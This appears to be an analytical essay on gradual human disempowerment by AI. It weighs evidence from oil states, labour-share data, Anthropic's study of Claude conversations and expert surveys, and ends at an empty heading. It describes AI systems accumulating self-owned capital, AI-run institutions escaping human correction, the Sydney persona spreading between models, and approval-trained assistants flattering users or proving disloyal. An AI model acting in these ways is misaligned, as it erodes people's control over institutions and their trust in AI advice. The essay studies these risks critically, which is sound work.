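Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past. They used data from 1800 to 2006 and a statistical method called fixed effects, which removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its location. If oil weakens democracy, countries should tend to become less democratic as they rely on it more. Haber and Menaldo found no such tendency, and some of their results even suggested that resources help democracy.

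Their method of comparing countries with their own past can miss oil's effect on democracy. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it discovered oil and remains one, so the comparison shows no change, but oil might have prevented a transition to democracy. Haber and Menaldo tried to solve this problem by specifying how countries would have developed without their resources, but nobody can observe that directly.

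Andersen and Ross then re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that their opponents might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that since about 1980 oil has markedly reduced the chance that an authoritarian country will become a democracy. An average over two centuries can hide this change, which they attribute to governments gaining control in the 1970s of oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

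Ross was defending his own earlier work, but the explanation fits the theory well, because oil can free a government from its taxpayers only if the government gets the money. The dispute isn't over, though. In his review of the research, *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross writes that many puzzles remain unresolved and calls for new data.

On balance, the evidence suggests that oil revenue has helped authoritarian governments survive in recent decades. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one, and it may be a better guide than Saudi Arabia to how a rich democracy would respond to wealth from AI.

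Norway's government still taxes wages and needs people to serve as soldiers and officials. AI could weaken all of these ties at once, which no oil discovery has done, so its effect could be much larger than oil's. It could also be different in kind, because a government that depended on taxes from a few AI companies would need to keep their owners happy. Power might then pass to a small group of people instead of to AI.

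### People whom the state does not need

Being needed doesn't always bring influence. Foreign workers in Qatar do most of the work but cannot vote. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people for their wealth and gave them no say in how they lived. Workers gain influence from their work only if they can withhold it, and slaveholders used violence to prevent that. These cases limit the theory but don't refute it, since workers who are free to strike would still lose their leverage if AI could replace them.

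Pensioners are a harder case for the theory, because rich countries spend heavily on them even though most have stopped working. Voting helps protect them, and in many countries they vote at higher rates than young people. Workers also support pensions because they expect to grow old and do not want their parents to be poor. Many retired people own homes and have savings, and the public tends to feel that people who paid into a pension have earned it.

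Some of this protection depends on people whom the state does need. A government that abolished pensions would anger its workers, including those in the army and the tax office. If it hardly needed workers either, pensioners would lose powerful allies.

People would still have the vote, which counts equally whether or not the voter has a job. This is the best reason to think they could keep their influence after losing their economic role. But somebody has to count the votes and make the loser leave office. If AI did both, the value of the vote would depend on who controlled the AI.

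People with severe lifelong disabilities are harder still to fit into the theory. Many will never hold a job or pay much tax, yet many states fund their care. Their relatives campaign for them, and so do strangers who have nothing to gain. Moral conviction influences what governments do, and it need not disappear when people's work loses its value.

These examples show that a state can serve some people without needing their work. They don't show how it would treat people if it needed almost none of them, because every state that now protects pensioners and disabled people also depends on a large working population.

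### Redistribution and ownership

Redistribution could restore much of people's spending power. In the invented economy, a one-third tax on the 900 that does not go to labour would raise 300. If the government gave this money to workers, they would have 400 in total, or 40 percent of all income, and would be more than six times as rich as before AI.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would solve an economic problem but create a political one. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative. If it instead taxed AI and distributed the revenue, it would need its citizens less, and they would have less influence over it. They would also depend on its payments, which it could threaten to stop.

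Alaska is a small-scale test case. The state has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend from the fund. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Two years later, voters elected a governor who had promised much larger dividends. So a government can reduce such payments, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, but voters can punish it while elections still work. Most Alaskans also had other income, and people who lived entirely on the dividend would have been in a weaker position to resist.

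Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, would rather keep people in work than rely on cash payments. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), he wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when jobs are plentiful. This might preserve some influence as well as income, provided that people need the work done. Nurses can threaten to strike because patients would suffer, but workers whose jobs exist only to give them a wage would have no such leverage.

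Another proposal is for people to live on capital, such as shares in AI companies. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) considers a future in which humanity contributes almost nothing to the economy but still collects most of the profits because it owns everything. Millidge accepts that this is possible, and perhaps close to the best outcome for people, but doubts that ownership alone would secure it.

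As Kulveit and colleagues summarize his argument, owners of old wealth can lose power when technology advances quickly. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This could happen even if the aristocrats kept their land, because new industrial fortunes could outgrow theirs.

The analogy is limited because the entrepreneurs were also people. For humanity as a whole to lose out, wealth would have to pass to something other than humans. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. Suppose people hold 90 percent of all capital and such systems hold 10 percent, and both earn 10 percent a year. If people spend half of their returns while the AI systems reinvest everything, the AI systems will own more than half of all capital after about 47 years. With returns of 30 percent, it would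 take about 18 years.

A law against AI ownership could prevent this if governments enforced it. But people could also lose control of companies they still owned. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, whom they can question and replace. If AI ran a company in ways that no shareholder could understand, shareholders might still earn money but have very little influence.

Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that people might become too weak to preserve their property rights. Spreading ownership widely could still help, because a government might find it harder to seize millions of people's shares than to cut a payment in its yearly budget. But like redistribution, broad ownership works only if people keep enough influence over the state.

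### The labour market in 2026

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that labour's share of US GDP had stayed close to 60 percent for over a century. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the share at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) gives a figure of 63.9 percent for early 2000.

A broader measure has also fallen. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports Commerce Department figures showing that pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of all income earned in the country. On these figures, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two measures cover different parts of the economy and treat the self-employed differently, so the gap between 52.8 and 49.6 percent does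 not mean that labour's share fell by three points in one quarter.

AI cannot explain the whole decline, since much of it came before companies had capable AI systems. GDN Online, a news site, attributes the long fall partly to weaker trade unions and globalization. AI may have added to it recently, but the total is not enough to determine by how much.

In the invented economy, workers' income rose by two-thirds even though their share fell. Workers in the United States have not clearly gained in absolute terms. Their hourly compensation after inflation was 0.1 percent lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

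AI seems most likely to affect white-collar jobs. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown, the report extended the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 and compared it with actual white-collar employment. The trend implied about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million.

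White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say this is mainly because employers aren't hiring, rather than because they are laying people off.

The size of the gap depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) supports their caution, because it dates job losses in the main white-collar industries to late 2022, when few companies could have replaced many office workers with AI.

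Job advertisements provide somewhat better evidence that AI is involved. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. This pattern would be expected if companies had begun to invest less in training people for work that AI can do. But the industries that use AI most may also be the ones that hired too many people during the pandemic, so the comparison does not fully separate the two causes.

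Even if AI had caused the entire shortfall, the report would measure jobs, not influence. The people companies did not hire may have found other work, and they can still vote. Most of the income that no longer goes to workers still goes to human owners. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want economists to measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. They also want figures on how much money AI systems spend without supervision, which would indicate more directly whether people were losing control.

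## Gradual disempowerment: how the loss could spread and become permanent

People who lost influence over one institution might regain it through another. Workers with no bargaining power could still vote, and citizens whose government ignored them could still persuade one another to resist. To show that gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, Kulveit and colleagues must therefore argue that the loss would also reach culture, that it would spread from one system to the next, and that people could not later reverse it.

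### Culture and its human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to mean beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They take their approach from the study of cultural evolution, which treats ideas a little like species. A recipe, a religion or a rumour survives if people keep copying it, whether or not it benefits them.

Harmful ideas have had one natural limit because only living people could hold them and pass them on. Useful inventions such as money helped the communities that adopted them, and spread as those communities grew. Ideas that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when other communities outcompeted it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex and marriage, had several thousand American members in the nineteenth century. They could replace members only by recruiting or adopting outsiders, and just a handful remain today.

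This limit has never been reliable, as the wars and genocides of the twentieth century show. But AI could remove it by taking over every role that people play in culture. If AI systems write articles, choose which ones to recommend and read most of them, an idea could succeed because it is easy for AI to process and repeat, or because it benefits AI systems.

For example, suppose a movement persuades its 1,000 followers to refuse medical treatment. Each year it loses a fifth of its followers to death or disillusionment, and every ten followers recruit one newcomer. The movement shrinks by 10 percent a year and has about 350 followers after a decade. If automated accounts bring in another 200 recruits a year regardless of its size, the movement instead grows toward 2,000 followers, the point at which new recruits replace the 400 people it loses each year.

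Somebody still has to pay for those accounts, so for now the accounts' owners, rather than the followers, limit how far the idea can spread. That limit would disappear only if AI systems could keep spreading the idea without any person's support.

Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as an early example of an idea that AI helps to spread. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and both the posts and the articles ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. The example shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through human culture. But people did much of the copying because they found Sydney fascinating. The harm was also small, and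 companies now usually adjust their models to suppress such behaviour.

AI could also make culture more harmful while catering entirely to human tastes. People took years to become wary of spam, online propaganda and addictive games. If AI can test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory in a day, the most persuasive one may spread before people learn to distrust it.

People would have good reasons to let AI into their social lives. Few people have a friend with unlimited patience, and AI can offer everyone something like one. Once most conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it may be left out, much as someone who refuses to hire a lawyer struggles in court.

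In the milder outcome, human culture thrives but matters less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the extreme outcome, AI systems produce culture mainly for one another, and people become a resource in ideological battles they barely understand.

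Culture is also harder to assess than the economy, because it changes what people want. If AI-made media persuaded everyone to be content without any influence, culture would still count as aligned, because it would give people what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reply that we can still ask how a culture affects people's welfare. That is reasonable, but it judges culture by welfare instead of by what people want, and people disagree about welfare too.

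### Handing judgement to a chatbot

People can already let AI influence their beliefs and choices in individual conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this might harm them. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

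Sharma and colleagues studied what they call situational disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their values. A transcript usually doesn't show whether any of this happened, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for it.

Their sample was 1.5 million conversations on the consumer website Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers saw summaries of groups of conversations instead of individual users' messages. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is generous for a four-level scale, because it counts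 "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

Anthropic's summary of the research gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might let Claude make decisions in many parts of their life. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

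Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and to have acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures probably undercount the harm, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics cannot fully explain the trend. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of people doing so may have changed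 during the year. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers do not claim to know the cause.

According to Anthropic, people in these conversations asked Claude what to do or whether they were right and accepted the answer, and Claude generally wasn't pushing them in a particular direction. Users gave these conversations more approval than average, so companies that train chatbots to win approval could reward behaviour that weakens people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested one scoring model of the kind that developers use in training and found that it did little to encourage or discourage such answers, which suggests that this kind of training might not make the problem worse but would not solve it.

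Sharma and colleagues distinguish the individual harm they measured from the societal disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which they call "more permanent, structural, and pervasive". Someone misled by a chatbot can still vote, go on strike or change their mind. Societal disempowerment would leave people with fewer ways to influence anything, however clearly they saw what was happening. An accountant, for example, may understand her situation perfectly and still have no leverage over an employer who does not need accountants. Sharma and colleagues therefore say that societal disempowerment could occur with or without much individual harm.

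They also suggest how harm to individuals could contribute to harm to society. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone before AI can replace either. If those working with AI let it make their value judgements, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appeared to be doing it. The conversations do not test this idea, so the rates in the table do not measure how far gradual disempowerment has gone.

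### How one system could weaken another

Governments regulate markets, voters replace governments, and campaigners change voters' minds, so a healthy system may be able to correct a failing one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also carry harmful influence. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

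AI companies could do something similar without wanting to disempower anyone. A company that sells automated workers has a commercial reason to oppose laws protecting human jobs. It can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising, and if these succeed, it sells more automated workers and has more to spend. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

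But the tobacco example also supports the opposite conclusion. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12 percent did by the early 2020s. Doctors, courts, campaigners and legislators used the same connections against the tobacco industry, and largely won. This took decades, however, and the industry could not replace the doctors or the legislators.

Protecting one system can also place a heavier burden on another. Redistribution, for example, makes people depend more on the state. If the state protects people from manipulative AI media, it gains power over what they see and hear, which could weaken democracy. Giving voters more direct control of the state would help, but it would also leave the state more exposed to whatever ideas AI was spreading among them.

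Shifting a burden from one system to another is harmless if the second system is sound. Many governments that answer to their voters have regulated media companies without becoming tyrannies. The argument holds only if every available system is weakening at the same time.

Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to lose control of the economy, culture and the state together, because decision-makers in each system will find AI cheaper, faster or more pleasant than people. Suppose humans have a 20 percent chance of losing control of each system. The chance of losing control of all three is 0.8 percent if the risks are independent, but 20 percent if one common cause decides all three.

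Companies, armies and broadcasters can save money by replacing people, but voters gain nothing comparable by giving up their votes. An institution that people control directly might therefore stay under human control longer than a market would, provided officials and soldiers still carried out its decisions.

### From weaker influence to irreversible loss

Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual loss as "global and permanent". They do not set out the reasoning for permanence in one place, but its steps seem to be these:

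1. People's means of correcting institutions, from strikes to rebellion, become less effective as institutions need people less.
2. People would have to use those same means to reverse the change.
3. The longer the change continues, the harder it is to reverse, until people no longer have enough influence to do it.

Some historical evidence supports this. Even the worst past regimes relied on people, who therefore kept some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. Institutions that ran on AI might survive even if they completely failed to meet people's needs.

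This makes it plausible that recovery would become harder, but not that it would become impossible. That last step assumes a tipping point below which people lose influence faster than they win it back. For example, if people's influence were scored out of 100, automation might take away 5 points each year while people won back a tenth of their current score. At 60 they would win back 6 points and gain 1 overall, but at 40 they would win back only 4, so they would lose 1 and be weaker the following year. The tipping point would be 50, and people who started at 40 would have no influence left after about 17 years.

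The tipping point exists only because people's power to recover depends on how much influence they still have. If they could win back 6 points a year no matter how weak they were, they would recover from any score. Nobody has measured either rate in the real world, and Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points as a question for future research. They still treat the loss as permanent in the last of their six claims and again in their summary and conclusion, although this is the paper's most important claim and they haven't shown it.

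On Greaves's view, a loss can count as an existential catastrophe if recovery is very unlikely, even if it isn't impossible. But Kulveit and colleagues would still need reasons to expect the loss to last for a very long time, and two possibilities make it uncertain that it would.

One objection is that some countries might keep people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that gives up AI's economic benefits could fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in states where people have the least influence. That would put pressure on the cautious country, but a wealthy democracy with nuclear weapons might withstand it for a long time.

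Alternatively, the new institutions might not last. An economy that no human understands could break down because of its own errors, and the survivors might rebuild it with people in control. This is hardly reassuring, since the breakdown could also leave no survivors.

### Would people fight back?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of this kind leave out conflict. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account alongside Kasirzadeh's, in which accumulated harms lead to a collapse. In both, he says, every feedback loop makes the danger worse, and society moves toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects AI to provoke countermobilisation, with people who feel threatened by it organising against those who benefit.

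Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage training data and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

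Jedlička also thinks a prediction can defeat itself. If enough people believe that AI is about to transform society, they may act on that belief before the technology is ready, and so change what happens. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and they propose regulation, taxes and cultural norms to slow it. The charge that they ignore opposition therefore goes too far, but they mostly expect resistance to weaken as AI advances. Jedlička argues that it might also grow, because people fight harder when they have more to lose. In the invented scoring system, if people won back a fifth of their score each year instead of a tenth, the tipping point would fall from 50 to 25.

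Jedlička's examples support his case less than they first appear to. The Luddites lost, and he concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI, but they had leverage because studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. The cases suggest that resistance is most likely to succeed while employers still depend on the people resisting.

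Elections offer a more orderly way to resist. The US midterm elections of November 2026 cannot yet settle the question, because the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. They would support Jedlička's view if the new members passed laws to keep people in important roles, and companies obeyed those laws. Public anger about AI would be weaker evidence by itself, since politicians can respond with easy measures that do nothing to slow automation, such as labels on AI-generated pictures.

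Jedlička is also right that countries will differ. He expects the European Union's protections for workers to soften the shock of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party to control both the technology and what people say about it. Such differences make a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely, but ordinary people could still lose influence in individual countries, and tight control by a ruling party would leave them with little.

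He accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against assuming that societies will survive this technology because they survived earlier ones. His critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but less reason to think that people would win.

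### Would AI assistants protect their users?

Another objection is that if engineers succeed in aligning AI with its users, everybody could have an assistant as capable as the systems that companies and governments use. It could warn a voter that a harmless-looking law would weaken the courts, explain a 900-page regulation in terms she understood, or point out that an advertisement was exploiting her loneliness.

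Assistants might also help people act together. Collective action often fails because millions of people cannot negotiate or check who is keeping a promise. Their assistants could do both within hours and propose an agreement that left everyone better off. On this view, people would lose their influence only if they knowingly chose to, and few would. Kulveit and colleagues' own proposed remedies include AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with faster competition.

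They reply that good advice does not remove competitive pressure. Suppose 100 firms could each save $1 million by replacing their staff with AI. Each replacement also weakens people's control over the economy, which costs the 100 owners $3 million in total, split equally. An owner who automates gains $1 million and bears only $30,000 of that cost, so a loyal assistant would tell her to go ahead. But if every owner follows the same advice, each gains $1 million, bears $3 million in costs and ends up $2 million worse off.

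The assistants could foresee this and propose that nobody automate. But each owner would still gain $970,000 by breaking the agreement, so the penalty for breaking it would have to be larger. If the owners wanted the agreement, their assistants could draft it and watch for cheating, and a court could enforce it. The objection is therefore fairly strong in a country with working courts. It is weaker between countries, where no court can impose the penalty, and weaker still if people start bargaining only after losing their influence over the courts.

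The assistants also might not be loyal. Sharma and colleagues found that people often approve of answers that weaken their judgement, so a company that trained assistants on approval might produce ones that rarely gave unwelcome warnings. And a rich company could afford to run far more AI than a private citizen, so even a citizen with a loyal assistant might be outmatched.

### What the experts surveyed thought

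In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 AI risks, including "loss of human agency and autonomy". They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

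Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new precautions, and once assuming that they would take practical, affordable ones. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy, so it could be far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

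Without new precautions, experts expected the five most severe risks to be dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralization of power, and false information. Loss of human agency was not among them. With precautions, experts gave every risk at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but gave only five risks more than 10 percent. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its chance was between 5 and 10 percent. It was also not among the five risks that experts most often named in their top three concerns.

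These answers are weak evidence of whether Kulveit and colleagues are right. Five years is a short time for a gradual process, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine catastrophic harm from an attack than from slow social change. The experts may also have been unusually worried about AI, because many volunteered for the survey and they rated risks in their own fields.

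The category is also a poor match for gradual disempowerment. Its definition covers people who delegate key decisions to AI, feel disempowered or become mentally weaker, but it leaves out companies and states that no longer need people. Other parts of the scenario fall under different headings, including one for centralization of power and one for inequality and unemployment. Experts gave each of those two an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. Saeri and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues' argument when discussing why such risks might persist. Researchers would have to ask experts about a much longer period, and about the chances of recovery, to find out whether they expect a permanent loss of human influence.

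## The two concepts tested on the same cases

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered a way to trace the causes of almost any harm, whereas Kulveit and colleagues described one process and its end state. Both concepts can therefore apply to the same situation, and either can apply without the other.

| | Structural risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What it names | A way of analysing causes, or a risk with mainly structural causes | A process and its end state |
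| Mechanism | Incentives push many people toward harmful choices | Institutions need people less, so people lose their hold over them |
| Does it need rivals? | Usually has them, but needs only several actors | No, though rivals speed it up |
| Speed | Anything from minutes to decades | Gradual, probably years or decades |
| End state | None in particular | Permanent loss of human influence |
| Does harm arrive as an event? | Sometimes, as with a war or a crash | Usually not |

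A risk is structural if it passes the one-actor test, meaning it would stay about as high if one actor behaved differently. Gradual disempowerment requires that AI replace people, that they lose influence as a result, and that they eventually cannot regain it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain why the possibility of recovery matters. People can delegate a lot to AI and still keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a city that lets AI control its traffic lights has lost little if the council can cancel the contract and its engineers still know how to run the lights.

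### Exposed submarines and a nuclear war

Suppose AI lets two nuclear states track each other's submarines. Each fears it could no longer retaliate after an attack, and in a crisis one of them strikes first. This is a structural risk but not gradual disempowerment.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists this scenario among those that can occur without bad intent or incompetence. The one-actor test fits it less neatly than it fits a crowded market, because there are only two states. If each has a 10 percent chance of striking first in a crisis, the chance of war is about 19 percent. If one state secretly resolves never to strike first, the chance falls by nearly half, to 10 percent. It would fall further if that state could prove its resolve, because its rival would have less to fear.

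But neither state can make its submarines hard to find again just by being peaceful. As long as the submarines remain exposed, any future leaders will face the same pressure. That pressure is the kind of cause Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to notice, so the case still belongs under structural risk.

The war is not gradual disempowerment, because people run both governments until the missiles land and AI has replaced some analysts at most. The war could leave the survivors without any influence, and it could even be an existential catastrophe, but that would be because bombs had destroyed their institutions, not because AI had taken over their roles in them.

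The verdict would change if both states let AI decide when to launch because human leaders were too slow. Leaders would then lose influence over their own armed forces under pressure from a rival, even if no war followed.

### Automated companies that trade with one another

In the production web scenario, automated companies trade more and more with one another until people can no longer control them. Structural risk applies because one company's restraint would change little. Gradual disempowerment also applies, because the companies eventually no longer need people as workers or customers.

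*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single agent causing a single defining event. Both concepts fit that description. However, the paper models the harm as ending with people who cannot afford to survive, and it recommends meeting people's social and economic needs. That would not by itself prevent relative disempowerment, in which people live well but lose their influence.

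Some critics doubt that competition alone would disempower everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an informal online critique, argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either involve misaligned AI or leave a few people with most of the power. It offers a guess that humanity as a whole is about a tenth as likely to lose power despite well-aligned AI as it is to suffer extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

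One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that competition could cause misalignment. Even if engineers knew how to align AI, the aligned version might perform worse, and companies that used it might fall behind. This is plausible, but the co-author concedes that misaligned AI may do much of the damage. The critique is therefore a reason to think the outcome less likely if aligned AI performs about as well as misaligned AI. It doesn't change the classification, since both concepts would apply if the companies did escape human control.

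### A world government with no rivals

If competition does much to create an automated economy, ending competition might seem to be the cure. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could prevent such a future by banning harmful practices that give their users a military or economic advantage. States could also prevent it through strong agreements, or through defences so effective that each could ignore its rivals.

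Suppose a world government has no enemies. It employs 200 million officials and soldiers at $50,000 a year each, which costs $10 trillion a year. AI can do the same work for a tenth of the price. Over twenty years, the government replaces nearly all of them with AI and spends the savings, about $9 trillion a year, on hospitals and parks.

Nobody involved wishes the public harm, but the government no longer needs its citizens as officials or soldiers. If most of the wealth it taxes also comes from AI, the government hardly needs them as taxpayers either.

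The citizens have gradually lost control of the state, but the risk was probably not structural. If the government had kept human officials, no rival would have punished it, and most of the danger would have disappeared. If the government counts as one actor, the case fails the one-actor test.

An analyst could instead look inside the government. A minister who refuses to automate her department might be replaced by someone who will meet the budget, so changing one minister's conduct might achieve little. But the cabinet sets the budget and could choose to remove that pressure. As with Uber, whether the risk counts as structural depends on who is treated as the actor, here the minister or the cabinet, but the government's need for its citizens disappears in both cases.

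If the leaders kept their own power, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out, a few people would have gained control at everyone else's expense, but humanity as a whole would not have lost it. Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power can become empty. British kings once had a lot of control over customs duties and could use the money. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has very little control over it. Leaders who relied on AI to run a government might similarly end up approving whatever it recommended.

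Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, rebels overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. This history supports Kulveit's point that titles can outlast power, but it is poor evidence that rulers would lose power without resisting. If the world government's leaders did keep control, the case would have the mechanism of gradual disempowerment without its full end state.

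### AI advisers and companions that people prefer

People might also give up influence because they like what AI offers. Suppose they ask AI for advice because its answers are better informed than their friends', and spend their evenings with AI companions because they enjoy it. After a generation, most people consult AI before they vote, marry or change jobs. Nobody has forced them to, and they are not competing with anyone.

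The case still passes the one-actor test, because society would hardly change if one person in a billion went back to asking friends. Shah and colleagues count AI companions among structural risks. They also include the danger that society's values become fixed because everyone relies on the same assistant for morally important decisions.

If everyone used the same assistant, the conduct of the company that made it would matter greatly. The company might be able to remove much of the risk by changing the assistant's design, and the case would then fail the test. If there were twenty such companies, one that encouraged its users to think for themselves might lose them to the others. There would then be a race among the suppliers rather than the users.

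The word "structural" also fits somewhat loosely, since enjoying a conversation is a weaker incentive than fear of bankruptcy. But free choices can create stronger pressures later. Suppose a neighbourhood association has 60 active members and needs 50 for the council to take it seriously. If ten members leave to spend their evenings with AI, the council still listens. When an eleventh leaves, it stops, and the 49 who wanted to stay lose their influence and have less reason to turn up.

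It is harder to say whether this is gradual disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people do, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. It also argues that people would probably keep control of culture as long as they have most of the money, because whoever produces films, news or advice must please the customers.

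Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what customers want. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts that influence right-wing political debate in the United States, although the people in India and Pakistan who run them have very little money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further and suggests that, in a world full of persuasive AI, people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which systems they use most.

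The accounts show that influencing opinion does not require wealth, but people run them and profit from them. They are therefore better evidence that some people could use AI to shape what others want than that AI would do so for itself.

If people can still dismiss their AI advisers and manage without them, they have delegated decisions without losing control. The case becomes gradual disempowerment if they can no longer do so, either because they have lost the skills and associations they would need or because AI has shaped their wishes so thoroughly that they never think of trying. This could happen without any race among the people who lost their influence.

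### A ruler who wants to be free of the public

A president who fears that her soldiers and officials might disobey her could replace both with AI, so that she can ignore the public.

This is misuse, because she deliberately uses AI for a bad end. Changing her mind or removing her from office would eliminate most of the danger, so the case fails the one-actor test. It also fails Shah and colleagues' condition that no human or AI intends the harm.

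In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes a group that uses AI to seize power from a world that AI has made so complex that humans struggle to understand and shape it. The president is an example of the first, and the automated companies create the second. The president may understand her country well, and she has not lost her influence over it.

But the president's plan works only because AI frees her from needing soldiers and officials. The world government no longer needs them either, although its leaders mean well. Checks on who may buy military AI might stop the president, but they would not restrain a government that everyone trusted. A law requiring humans to hold most army and police posts could restrain both. It would also protect the public if a less scrupulous leader succeeded a well-meaning one.

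Structural causes can also contribute to misuse. If coups are common in a region, many presidents will want soldiers who cannot rebel, and removing one president may only bring in another with the same fear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes another possibility, in which business and political elites let markets and cultural change continue until those elites hold nearly all power. The result would look much like a successful power grab, but it would be structural, because nobody would have planned it and removing one member of the elite would change little.

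### Displaced workers who can still vote

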